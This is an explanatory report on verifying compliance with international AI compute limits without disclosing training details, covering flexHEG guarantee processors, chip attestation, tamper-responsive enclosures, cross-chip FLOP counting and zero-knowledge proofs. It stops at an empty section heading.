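# Privacy-preserving verification of AI chip use for international agreements

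## The problem of proof without disclosure, and the flexHEG proposal

Privacy-preserving verification of AI chip use means proving to another party that a set of AI chips has kept to an agreed rule, without revealing what the chips computed. Developers train their largest AI models in data centres full of specialised chips, called accelerators. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, through an enormous number of arithmetic steps. The usual unit for these steps is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which a rule applies.

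Suppose two rival states agree not to train any model above that threshold. A year later, one announces that it has complied. The other wants proof, and will have to provide the same kind of proof in return. Under an agreement like this, each state is both a prover, which makes a claim about its own chips, and a verifier, which checks the other's claim.

A full record of a training run would let a verifier check how much computation it used, but would also expose what a rival would want to steal. The prover could hand over its training code, the logs of every chip and copies of the weights saved during the run, and the verifier's engineers could retrace the run and count the operations. An inspector with enough access to confirm that a state has held back could also take home what a rival needs to overtake it. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*,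 a 2025 call for research from an organisation that advises donors, notes that developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars producing weights, yet these are simple files that a thief could easily reuse.

A neutral inspector could avoid this problem by looking at everything and reporting only whether the state complied. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that a cloud company might do this within one country. Between major powers, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says it would be extremely difficult to find anyone whom all sides would trust with that access. It proposes using a hardware device instead.

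### The transparency–security trade-off

Arms-control negotiators have met the same difficulty with other weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that agreements are scarce because inspections that could prove a state's compliance would also reveal other information to its rival. The paper considers the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect. A workable agreement must make the detection of cheating likely enough (the transparency requirement) without giving the monitoring state too large a military advantage (the security requirement). Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

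Their model has a state A, which monitors, and a state B, which may arm. In each period B can spend k on a secret attempt that succeeds with probability λ, and A detects the attempt with probability τ. If B admits no inspectors, so that A relies on its own intelligence services, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here δ is the factor by which both sides discount future payoffs, S is the total value they save by keeping the deal, W is what B could expect from a conflict after acquiring the new weapons, and V is what B gets if the deal collapses. The left side is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, weighted by the probability that B would lose it by cheating, either because A detects the attempt or because it succeeds and the new weapons become known. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. If λ = 0.1, for example, raising τ from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the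 weight from 0.19 to 0.91, so a reward about a fifth as large would deter B from cheating, if nothing else changed.

When the extra detection comes from inspections, inspectors can also recruit agents or note targets, so in the model openness may improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. If this shift is large enough, A gains more by breaking the deal and using what it has learned than by complying.

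Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the findings to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could check by espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor alone. Some earlier scholars saw domestic politics as the main obstacle, but Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home object because the other side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy them. Three cases cannot settle how much each cause contributed,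 though domestic politics alone would not explain why the successful agreements so often covered weapons that outsiders could observe.

On this account, AI training is a hard case. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the computation inside it. The same chips also serve civilian work, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want agreements on dual-use technologies to limit valuable civilian uses. In the model's terms, the hardware proposal is meant to raise τ without changing either side's prospects in a conflict.

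### What a claim hides and what it reveals

For a compute threshold, Petrie and colleagues consider the claim that training a given model took less than X FLOP in total. The verifier learns which model or which chips the claim covers, what the limit was, and that the total stayed under it. The weights, the architecture (the layout of the model's network), the training data and the exact number of operations remain secret. A rival that already knew how well the model performs could use the exact number of operations to infer how efficient the prover's training methods are.

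Even if a prover answers truthfully about one model, it may have trained a larger one elsewhere. The verifier therefore also needs proof that no model above the threshold was trained on a given set of chips, which requires accounting for everything those chips did. Chips outside the set need other checks. Petrie and colleagues expect that an international body would have to monitor the relevant chip factories and keep a register of powerful chips, with espionage as a further safeguard.

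A compute limit suits this treatment because compute can be counted, but many other rules suit it less well. For example, a chip that searches software for security flaws does the same work whether its owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them, and Petrie and colleagues concede that no device on the chip could detect the difference.

### The parts of the device

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a small guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor observes the chip's work, checks it against a rule and signs the result. The secure enclosure is a physical casing around the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. One enclosure may also hold several AI chips that share a single guarantee processor.

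In the two-state example, the prover's engineers would load their training program much as they do now. The guarantee processors would keep a running tally of the operations behind each intermediate result, pass authenticated tallies from chip to chip, and compare the total with the threshold. If the total stayed below it, they would sign a short statement confirming this with a private cryptographic key held inside the enclosure. The prover would forward the statement to the verifier, who would check the signature without the training data or weights ever leaving the prover's control.

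The AI chip could in principle do this checking itself. Petrie and Aarne prefer a separate processor because it can be smaller and simpler, and because its designers can publish the whole design for inspection without revealing the chipmaker's trade secrets. It can also be used with a chip the verifier does not trust. In the version they consider most robust, all data entering and leaving the AI chip passes through a component called an interlock. The guarantee processor can then treat the chip as a black box, though the interlock has to keep pace with the chip's data traffic.

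Without the enclosure, an owner could rewire the hardware or extract the key and sign false statements. When its sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure wipes the secrets inside, including the key, and can also permanently disable the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The size of the enclosure is an open choice. A casing around a whole rack is probably quicker to design than one around each chip, but it is more likely to contain a part that needs repair, and an attacker who gets through it gains access to many chips at once.

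The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could change what the guarantee processor checks through a software update. The device would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had signed it. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate paying 1–2% more than the normal cost in typical scenarios, 5% more where regulation demands it, and 20% more with high-level backing.

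### Verifying past use and enforcing future limits

A state could use such a device only to verify what its chips have done, in which case the chips could still run anything, including a forbidden training run. After a forbidden run, the prover could not produce a valid claim, and other states would have to respond by ordinary means, such as sanctions. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows when somebody has opened it, sufficient for this purpose, because the aim is only to stop anyone from tampering with many devices unnoticed.

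To enforce a limit on future use, the guarantee processor would block any operation that takes a training run over the threshold. An owner who no longer minds being caught then has a reason to break open the enclosure and run the chips freely, and evidence of the break-in would come too late to prevent this. The enclosure therefore has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it permanently disables the chip before the attacker can bypass the rule.

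How much this difference matters depends on the attacker. Longview Philanthropy, using a classification by Aarne and colleagues, distinguishes covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to go unnoticed, from overt ones, such as a rival state that breaks the rules openly. It thinks hardware can deter covert adversaries but probably cannot stop overt ones. If that is right, verification is much closer to being achievable than enforcement, because only enforcement has to withstand an owner who attacks openly.

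The same distinction applies to treaties, which can be verification-based, with chips reporting compliance and states punishing violations, or ruleset-based, with the chips themselves blocking what the rules forbid. Petrie and colleagues also describe an intermediate option, the binding commitment, in which an owner voluntarily locks its chips into a rule for a fixed period and can prove to others that it has done so.

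### Where the proposal came from

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, developed the original concept, which focused on enforcement. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. The first use it listed was a limit on the total FLOP of a training run. The memo placed the necessary components between levels 2 and 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, and aimed to bring them all to level 7 or above. The longer *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple, dates from the same month.

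In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) described the concept as a division of trust. The owner must be able to trust that the hardware will never covertly leak or alter the owner's data, even after later updates. The governing authority must be able to trust that it will block forbidden computations, whatever the owner tries. Dalrymple broke the design into six smaller problems and said they were "not all completely solved".

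The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the fullest account, a three-part series dated April 2025 and released that June. Part I has the same authors as the interim report and gives an overview of the device, its uses, a possible path to adoption and its limits. Part II, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering options and includes a worked scheme for counting FLOP across many chips. Part III, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Aarne and Petrie, applies the device to particular problems of international security and then examines whether it could support a comprehensive agreement on frontier AI. The series uses a broader definition than Dalrymple's original, treating verification as a full alternative to enforcement.

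### Funding, prototypes and the 2027 goal

Private donors backed the early engineering work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants: $2.7 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson. The largest sums were for Earendil ($1.34 million, for projects on security layers and on standards) and Amodo Design ($1.23 million), followed by the University of Southern California ($512,000) and TamperSec ($461,000). The fund warned that some of the grants might not go through. Its *Initiative Committee* grant list adds $900,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for flexHEG prototyping, including $500,000 for Saturn Data, which brings the total to about $5 million. In its 2025 call, Longview Philanthropy envisaged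 another $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms and hoped to fund projects including a dedicated flexHEG research organisation.

Each demonstration so far concerns one part of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that monitors a chip through high-resolution measurements of its power use. Petrie and colleagues point to a prototype of mutually private model testing, in which the developer does not see the test and the tester does not see the model. It runs on existing confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read it. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a BSides Las Vegas talk supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, reported tests on real hardware of a tamper response that physically destroys the chip. TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware. In a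 hiring post by jonathan h, the company describes them as protecting even against nanometre-scale modifications, which is a demanding standard.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026) still listed tamper-proof enclosures and on-chip monitors among "proposed solutions". Its own method records the data that enters and leaves a cluster, from outside the chip. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) discusses a related option, network taps that intercept traffic between servers or between the chips and their users. Taps need no change to the chip, but they must catch all or almost all of the communication to be effective.

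The goal in the 2024 memo was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. By their own estimate, hardware built into the chip would miss that date. They estimate 1–4 years to change all the leading chip designs and another 2.7–3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development, a total of 3.7–7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. If work had started in April 2025, the new chips would have displaced the old ones by the end of 2028 at the earliest, and a start in December 2026 would move that to between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Only add-on devices for existing chips, or changes to firmware and software, could have met the 2027 goal, and these are generally easier to circumvent. Enclosures were still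 on a list of proposals in the spring of 2026, so large-scale deployment during 2027 looks unlikely even for add-on devices.

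## How a chip attests to its work, and when a rival could believe it

Cloud customers already rely on signed statements from AI chips. Before sending confidential data to a cloud machine, a company can request remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a description of its identity and the software it has loaded. A flexHEG device would use the same procedure to show that it was running the agreed checking software.

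### Remote attestation step by step

At the factory, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, fuses a private signing key into each of its current GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI accelerator). According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software or firmware can read this key afterwards. Anyone with the matching public key can check the chip's signature but cannot forge it. The signature identifies which chip signed a statement and reveals nothing about the chip's work, although a verifier who collects many statements can count the chips that signed them.

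When the chip starts, secure boot accepts only firmware (the chip's low-level software) that carries NVIDIA's signature. The hardware then measures the loaded software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. A verifier cannot reconstruct a program from its hash, and can only recognise the hash of a program it already has. Two states that agreed to limit compute would therefore have to publish the checking software, so that both knew its hash, but could keep their training code secret.

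Next, the verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip adds this number to its list of hashes and signs both with its private key. The new number prevents a prover from passing off an old report as current. The signed reply shows that the chip was switched on at that moment and how it was configured.

Finally, the verifier compares the signature with a list of known devices and the hashes with a list of approved software. NVIDIA runs an online service that does this for its customers, so it can see which chips they ask about. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA also supports offline checks against a local table of device keys. For use between states, they suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that outsiders could compare them.

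A successful check shows that a known chip started with known software. The check usually happens only once, at startup, so the loaded software has to record what the chip computes over the following months. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on systems that also sign the code and data loaded later, so that an auditor with the full logs can confirm how a developer trained a model. But giving an auditor the full logs raises the problem of disclosure again, and the owner can still run other jobs without these systems.

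### Confidential computing on current chips

Attestation would be of little use to cloud customers if the operator could read their data afterwards, so confidential computing keeps each customer's program in an encrypted section of the CPU's memory. To pass data to the GPU, the system encrypts it and places it in ordinary shared memory. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory.

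In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found that NVIDIA supported this only within a single server. On the Hopper generation of chips, a customer could use eight GPUs together, but the data sent over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, was not encrypted. The newer Blackwell generation can encrypt that traffic (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The software took longer, and release notes from that August still listed Blackwell's B200 chip in single-GPU mode only (NVIDIA, 2025).

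The eight-GPU mode now works, and NVIDIA has moved on to whole racks. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that protects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit, and NVIDIA lists the platform's chips as in full production. In a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented a way to extend the protection across several servers. They also listed unsolved problems, including how to bind many components into one system so that nobody can substitute a different part.

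*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much confidential computing slows eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, did not test security. Running a trained model was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software and 30–40% slower with poorly configured software. NVIDIA reports performance losses of 1.0–7.5% on the related B300.

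Training slows down more. With a common 16-bit number format, one training step for a 41-billion-parameter model went from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, an increase of 13%. A model of a different design slowed by 11%, and an 8-bit format raised the first model's slowdown to 24%. The arithmetic ran at almost full speed, and encrypting traffic between the GPUs caused nearly all the slowdown. Even 16-bit training on a single server therefore adds more than the 5% in extra costs that Petrie and Aarne guessed buyers would accept under regulation.

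A compute limit would apply to much larger systems. Each of those GPUs sustained about 550 trillion operations per second in confidential mode. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 5,800 GPUs a year, or a single 72-GPU rack 80 years. The proof therefore has to cover many racks, and nobody has published the overhead of confidential training at that scale. On the servers that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode also blocked direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, so data had to take a slower route through the CPU.

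### Why commercial attestation falls short between states

A cloud customer and a cloud operator may distrust each other, but both trust the chipmaker. Rival states may not trust it. NVIDIA installs the keys, signs the firmware and publishes the approved hashes, so China would have to believe that neither the company nor the US government had kept copies of the keys or signed a special version of the firmware. The United States would have the same doubts about Huawei, which has also built or announced a form of confidential computing (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

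The state that owns the chips has unlimited physical access to them and can work on them in a laboratory for years. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that NVIDIA's protection covers basic physical attacks, such as listening in on the connection between CPU and GPU, but list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Published physical attacks have already undermined commercial attestation. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs would cost $120 billion.

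Confidential mode also hides some of what a treaty verifier would want to see. It switches off the chip's performance counters because they could leak details of a customer's work, but Petrie and Aarne list these counters as one possible way to count FLOP. According to their report, the mode also blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly, which an added guarantee processor might need to do. They would still use software based on confidential computing as a stopgap for verification between states, backed by tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence agencies.

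### What flexHEG would add

FlexHEG would keep the steps of attestation but let each side trust the chipmaker less. The guarantee processor's design would be public, so any state could compare it with scans of randomly chosen processors. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using processors from three manufacturers and acting on the majority result. Another option is FPGAs, chips that engineers configure after manufacture, because their regular structure may make hidden changes easier to find.

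Any one accelerator in a large training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications, but the data passing between accelerators shows that they are working on the same model. All the AI chip's data must pass through the interlock, which would let the guarantee processor observe this traffic.

The owner would first declare which devices will exchange data, and encryption would then tie the run to those devices. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its intended recipients, generates a random session key to encrypt its outgoing data, and sends each recipient a copy of the session key that only that recipient can decrypt. A chip outside the declared set cannot read the traffic, so the owner cannot secretly add it to the run.

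The lookup can use a table stored on the device or an outside authority that approves each connection. An authority would give other states more assurance, but it would also learn how the owner arranges its clusters. Either way, each device uses the same session key for all its recipients. This saves work, but an attacker who compromises one recipient can read or imitate the sender's messages. To limit imitation, Petrie and Aarne would have the sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its private key.

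They estimate the cost of encryption by multiplying the bytes sent per second by the operations needed per byte, then dividing by the chip's total operations per second. For an H100, they assume 75 operations per byte and 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second, which gives

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.034

or about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all traffic to and from the chip's memory, at 3,000 gigabytes per second, would take about 11%. The PCIe connection, which leads to the wider network at 128 gigabytes per second, would take 0.5%. (The printed sum for PCIe repeats the memory figure by mistake, but the result is correct.)

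These figures cover only the arithmetic of encryption, and the actual slowdown can be larger. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting NVLink on the B200 reduced its bandwidth by 10–18% and raised the delay for small transfers from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. A purpose-built interlock might do better, but an allowance of only 3% would probably be too small.

### How far an enclosure can be trusted

All of this depends on the enclosure keeping each device's key secret. The closest precedents protect small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne found four such products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers have broken an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for a B200. The cooling system has to carry that heat out through the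 enclosure without giving an attacker a way in.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can likely defeat today's best enclosures, and that the effort needed per device is hard to estimate. For a limit on large training runs, that effort matters more than whether states can do it. If a specialist team needed a week for each device, opening the 5,800 devices in the year-long run above would take it more than a century. A method that opened hundreds of devices a day would make the enclosure nearly worthless for this purpose.

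### New chips or new network controllers

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give it the best view of the chip's work and make it hard to detach. But such chips would take 3.7–7.9 years to displace older ones.

Petrie and Aarne see the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, as a promising place for a faster retrofit. It already handles the traffic between servers, and current models can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second. Data-centre owners can also fit a controller from another manufacturer, as Amazon does in its own version of an NVIDIA rack. A third party might be able to carry out the retrofit without redesigning the AI chip, though they give no separate estimate of how long it would take.

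A controller at the edge of a server or rack cannot observe the NVLink traffic inside it. This may be tolerable for a compute limit, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on B200s would have to spread over many racks to finish in a reasonable time. The gap is more serious for rules about smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with much less computation. An owner could also disconnect an added controller more easily than a built-in one, so the retrofit would need its own enclosure. Large cloud companies would have to replace their custom network-management hardware, which would be expensive.

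### Agreeing on a design and watching its production

A published design helps only if rival states believe it has no hidden weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three ways to convince them.

The quickest route is for states to examine an existing design, but companies build commercial security hardware to resist less determined attackers and often tie it to their own proprietary systems. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips, would make a better starting point, but even a careful review might miss a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

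A joint design would make this kind of sabotage harder, because each side would have to justify every choice to the other. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need joint design most. Engineers can check a processor's logic with mathematical methods after the fact, but they have no comparable way to prove that a physical barrier is sound.

If cooperation on that scale proves impossible, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Both processors would check the same work, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor to pass a false result, although either could stop the other's chips by causing a mismatch. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, or perhaps two enclosures, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware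 from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, which they consider affordable.

Factories could still introduce flaws into a sound design. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each bloc at the production sites and sending finished processors to randomly chosen testing facilities. Inspectors would also take a random sample of complete devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, test whether the tamper response works, and compare detailed images of the chips with the approved design.

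If an attacker slips n compromised devices into production and inspectors test a fraction p of all devices, each compromised device escapes testing with probability 1 − p. All of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the inspectors test at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie mislabel this expression as the chance that none is sampled, but they use it correctly. With p = 1/1,000, the chance of catching at least one compromised device is 0.1% if there is only one, 63% for a batch of 1,000, and 99.7% for the 5,800 needed for the year-long run. These figures assume that the test always detects a compromised device. If it detected only half of them, the chance for the batch of 1,000 would fall to 39%.

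Sampling therefore protects a limit on large training runs far better than it protects model weights. A secret run above the limit needs thousands of compromised devices, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a single one may be enough to extract a powerful model. Inspectors would have to test 63% of the factory's output to have a 63% chance of catching that one device. Assigning devices to customers at random would help somewhat, because the attacker could not choose which data centre received the compromised one. Provers could also physically limit how much data the verification devices can send out, as Baker and colleagues suggest for monitoring equipment in general.

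### Other layers in case the chip fails

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined state. They draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Signed records of the chip's work | Untrusted suppliers, and flaws that are hard to fix after production |
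| Network taps | Samples of the data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with the declared work | Too imprecise to find small undeclared jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
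| National intelligence | Findings from informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other states cannot easily confirm the findings |

They group flexHEG with the network taps because it uses a separate device to check the AI chip. An ordinary tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the device that analyses it has the key. FlexHEG largely avoids this problem because its guarantee processor would control the encryption. Analogue sensors would account for compute from outside, by checking whether the declared jobs explain the chips' power use.

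The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the other three until engineers make substantial progress on them. They describe the six layers as "largely independent". If each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violator would have a 1 in 64 chance of escaping all six. In practice, some failures would coincide. A state that confined a secret project to a small, loyal team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work at once. Adding a hardware layer to one of these would therefore probably improve detection more than adding another layer that depends on the same people.

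## Proving a compute limit without revealing the training run

Even if a verifier trusts what a guarantee processor signs, the processor still has to calculate how much compute went into a model. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and each processor monitors only its own chip and the data arriving from other chips.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

Every device could keep a full record of the run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip executes about 10 kernels (small programs) per second and that describing each one takes about a kilobyte. With 100,000 chips, the shared record would grow by about a gigabyte every second. Their alternative is to keep a single number for each contributing chip.

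At the start, the owner switches every chip off and on to clear its memory. Each interlock creates a new session ID and sets its FLOP count to zero. It then counts its chip's operations, for example by reading performance counters, scanning the kernels or estimating them from power use. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every source and its FLOP count. The receiving interlock adds any source missing from its own log, and keeps the higher count where both logs contain the same source.

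Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running tally, B would return a total of 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. If the tally instead has a separate entry for each chip, B returns 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has its own entry, so it adds only B's and gets the correct total of 3,000. Chips in a real run exchange data many thousands of times, so double counting would soon make a single tally useless.

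Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so entries for a million sources take about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange, but it could matter for short messages. Sending 30 MB over an 800-gigabit link takes 0.3 milliseconds, about 20 times the delay that Asad and Grunseid measured for small encrypted transfers between GPUs. A cluster with a million sources would probably need intermediate nodes to summarise the counts of whole groups of chips, which Petrie and Aarne also suggest.

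A chip may also keep computing while it streams out a long result, which would make the attached log undercount its computation. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this extra work and halts the stream if the chip exceeds it. The allowance does not build up, because receivers keep the highest value for each source rather than adding values together.

The final weights leave the cluster with a receipt, a signed record of the computation that produced them. Petrie and Aarne would include the detailed log in the receipt, so that anyone who later combines several pieces of data can avoid counting the same chips twice. But the log also records how many chips took part and how much computation each one did, which a rival should not learn. For a rival, the guarantee processor can reduce the log to a signed statement that the total was below the limit, with a hash of the weights to identify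 the model.

### Outside data and discarded work

A developer could get around the compute count by saving a half-trained model and feeding it into a new run as "training data". Petrie and Aarne propose two defences, and in both the interlock first hashes all incoming data. In the first, an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it, and confirms that humans produced it. In the second, the developer must show that the hash already existed some time earlier, for instance in a public blockchain. Small amounts of unexplained data could still enter, but the interlock would log them so that they could not add up unnoticed.

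They calculate that with a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10^27 FLOP in successive runs would take at least 30 months. Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the delays add up to 27 months, plus the time the runs take. A delay of seconds may be enough to prevent developers from getting around the cap with parallel runs, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly.

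Both defences have drawbacks. The audit reintroduces a human inspector who reads some of the training data, and the delay rules out fresh material such as recent conversations with users. Synthetic data is easier to handle if other flexHEG chips generated it, because it can then come with its own receipt.

In a footnote, Petrie and Aarne concede that the log may miss computation for messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning traces. This gap deserves a fuller discussion because developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same problem many times and learns from the scores.

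For an honest developer, the gap is probably small. A chip's count covers everything it has done since it was switched on, so a chip that discards 15 attempts and sends the sixteenth reports the compute for all 16. Failed attempts also count if another monitored chip scores them or learns from them. A dishonest developer could run each attempt on a different chip, send only the successful one and restart the other 15 chips, which resets their counts to zero. If generating attempts took 80% of the run's true compute, the log would record the other 20% plus a sixteenth of the 80%, or 25%. A run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would then appear to meet a limit of 10^26. Counters that keep their values after a restart would expose this, but only if someone compares them with the receipts.

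### Accounting for every chip

A receipt covers only the model that the prover chooses to present, so the verifier still needs to establish that the same chips did not train a larger one. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 20% of its compute for training and 80% for inference (running finished models for users) but actually uses the whole facility for one large training run.

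Compute accounting deals with this by starting from the chips. The verifier establishes how many there are, how fast they work and how long they ran, which gives the most compute they could have supplied. The guarantee processors subtract the compute accounted for by receipts from this maximum, and the remainder must be too small for a forbidden run. They could do this calculation among themselves and publish only that the remainder is below an agreed percentage.

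If N chips each perform R FLOP per second and a fraction ε of their work is unexplained, a hidden run of L FLOP takes

t = L / (εNR)

At full use, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second supply about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If 10% of this compute is unexplained, a hidden run would need over three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. With a million chips and the same unexplained share, it would need about 12 days.

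The tolerable error therefore shrinks as fleets grow. To stop a hidden run from finishing within a year, the unexplained share must stay below about 32% for a fleet of 10,000 chips and about 0.32% for a fleet of a million. Either share equals the work of about 3,200 chips, so the owner of the larger fleet would have to account for almost every broken or missing device. Estimates from a building's power use are unlikely to be this accurate. Comparing receipts with the chips' theoretical maximum would not work either, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At this scale, the verifier needs a reliable count from each chip.

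### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Cryptography offers a way to check a computation without trusting the device that performed it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out the properties that a zero-knowledge proof must have:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover with a true statement can convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement.
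- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The prover would first commit to the starting weights, the training data and the final weights. Each commitment is a short value that fixes the weights or data without revealing them. The prover would then prove that the declared procedure produces the final weights from the starting weights in fewer than L operations, where L is the compute limit.

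Such proofs are possible at a reasonable cost because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose the prover claims that C = AB, where all three are n × n matrices. Recomputing AB in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. In a method known as Freivalds' check, the verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether

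C·r = A·(B·r)

The check requires three matrix-vector products, each with n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, the verifier performs 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

A wrong product is very unlikely to pass. If C differs from AB, then D = C − AB has at least one row with a nonzero entry, and the test can succeed only if that row multiplied by r gives zero. For any choice of the other entries of r, at most one value of the entry that multiplies the nonzero number gives zero. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about two billion and the verifier draws the entries of r at random from that whole range, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most about one in two billion.

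In this form the check hides nothing, because the verifier needs all three matrices. To hide them, the prover commits to A, B and C before anyone chooses r, since it could otherwise construct a false C that passes for that r. It then proves in zero knowledge that the committed matrices satisfy the equation. Many current systems use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a large calculation to a few values computed from the committed data at random points. Even these values leak a little information, so a zero-knowledge system masks them with random numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a fast system without this masking and estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would be enough to reveal a model's weights.

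Rounding also causes difficulty, because AI chips round their results as they go, and even an honestly computed product would usually fail Freivalds' exact test. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove a slightly different computation from the one the developer normally runs. In Solberg's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked next token (a word or piece of a word) differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions in a standard test text.

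### What the best systems can prove

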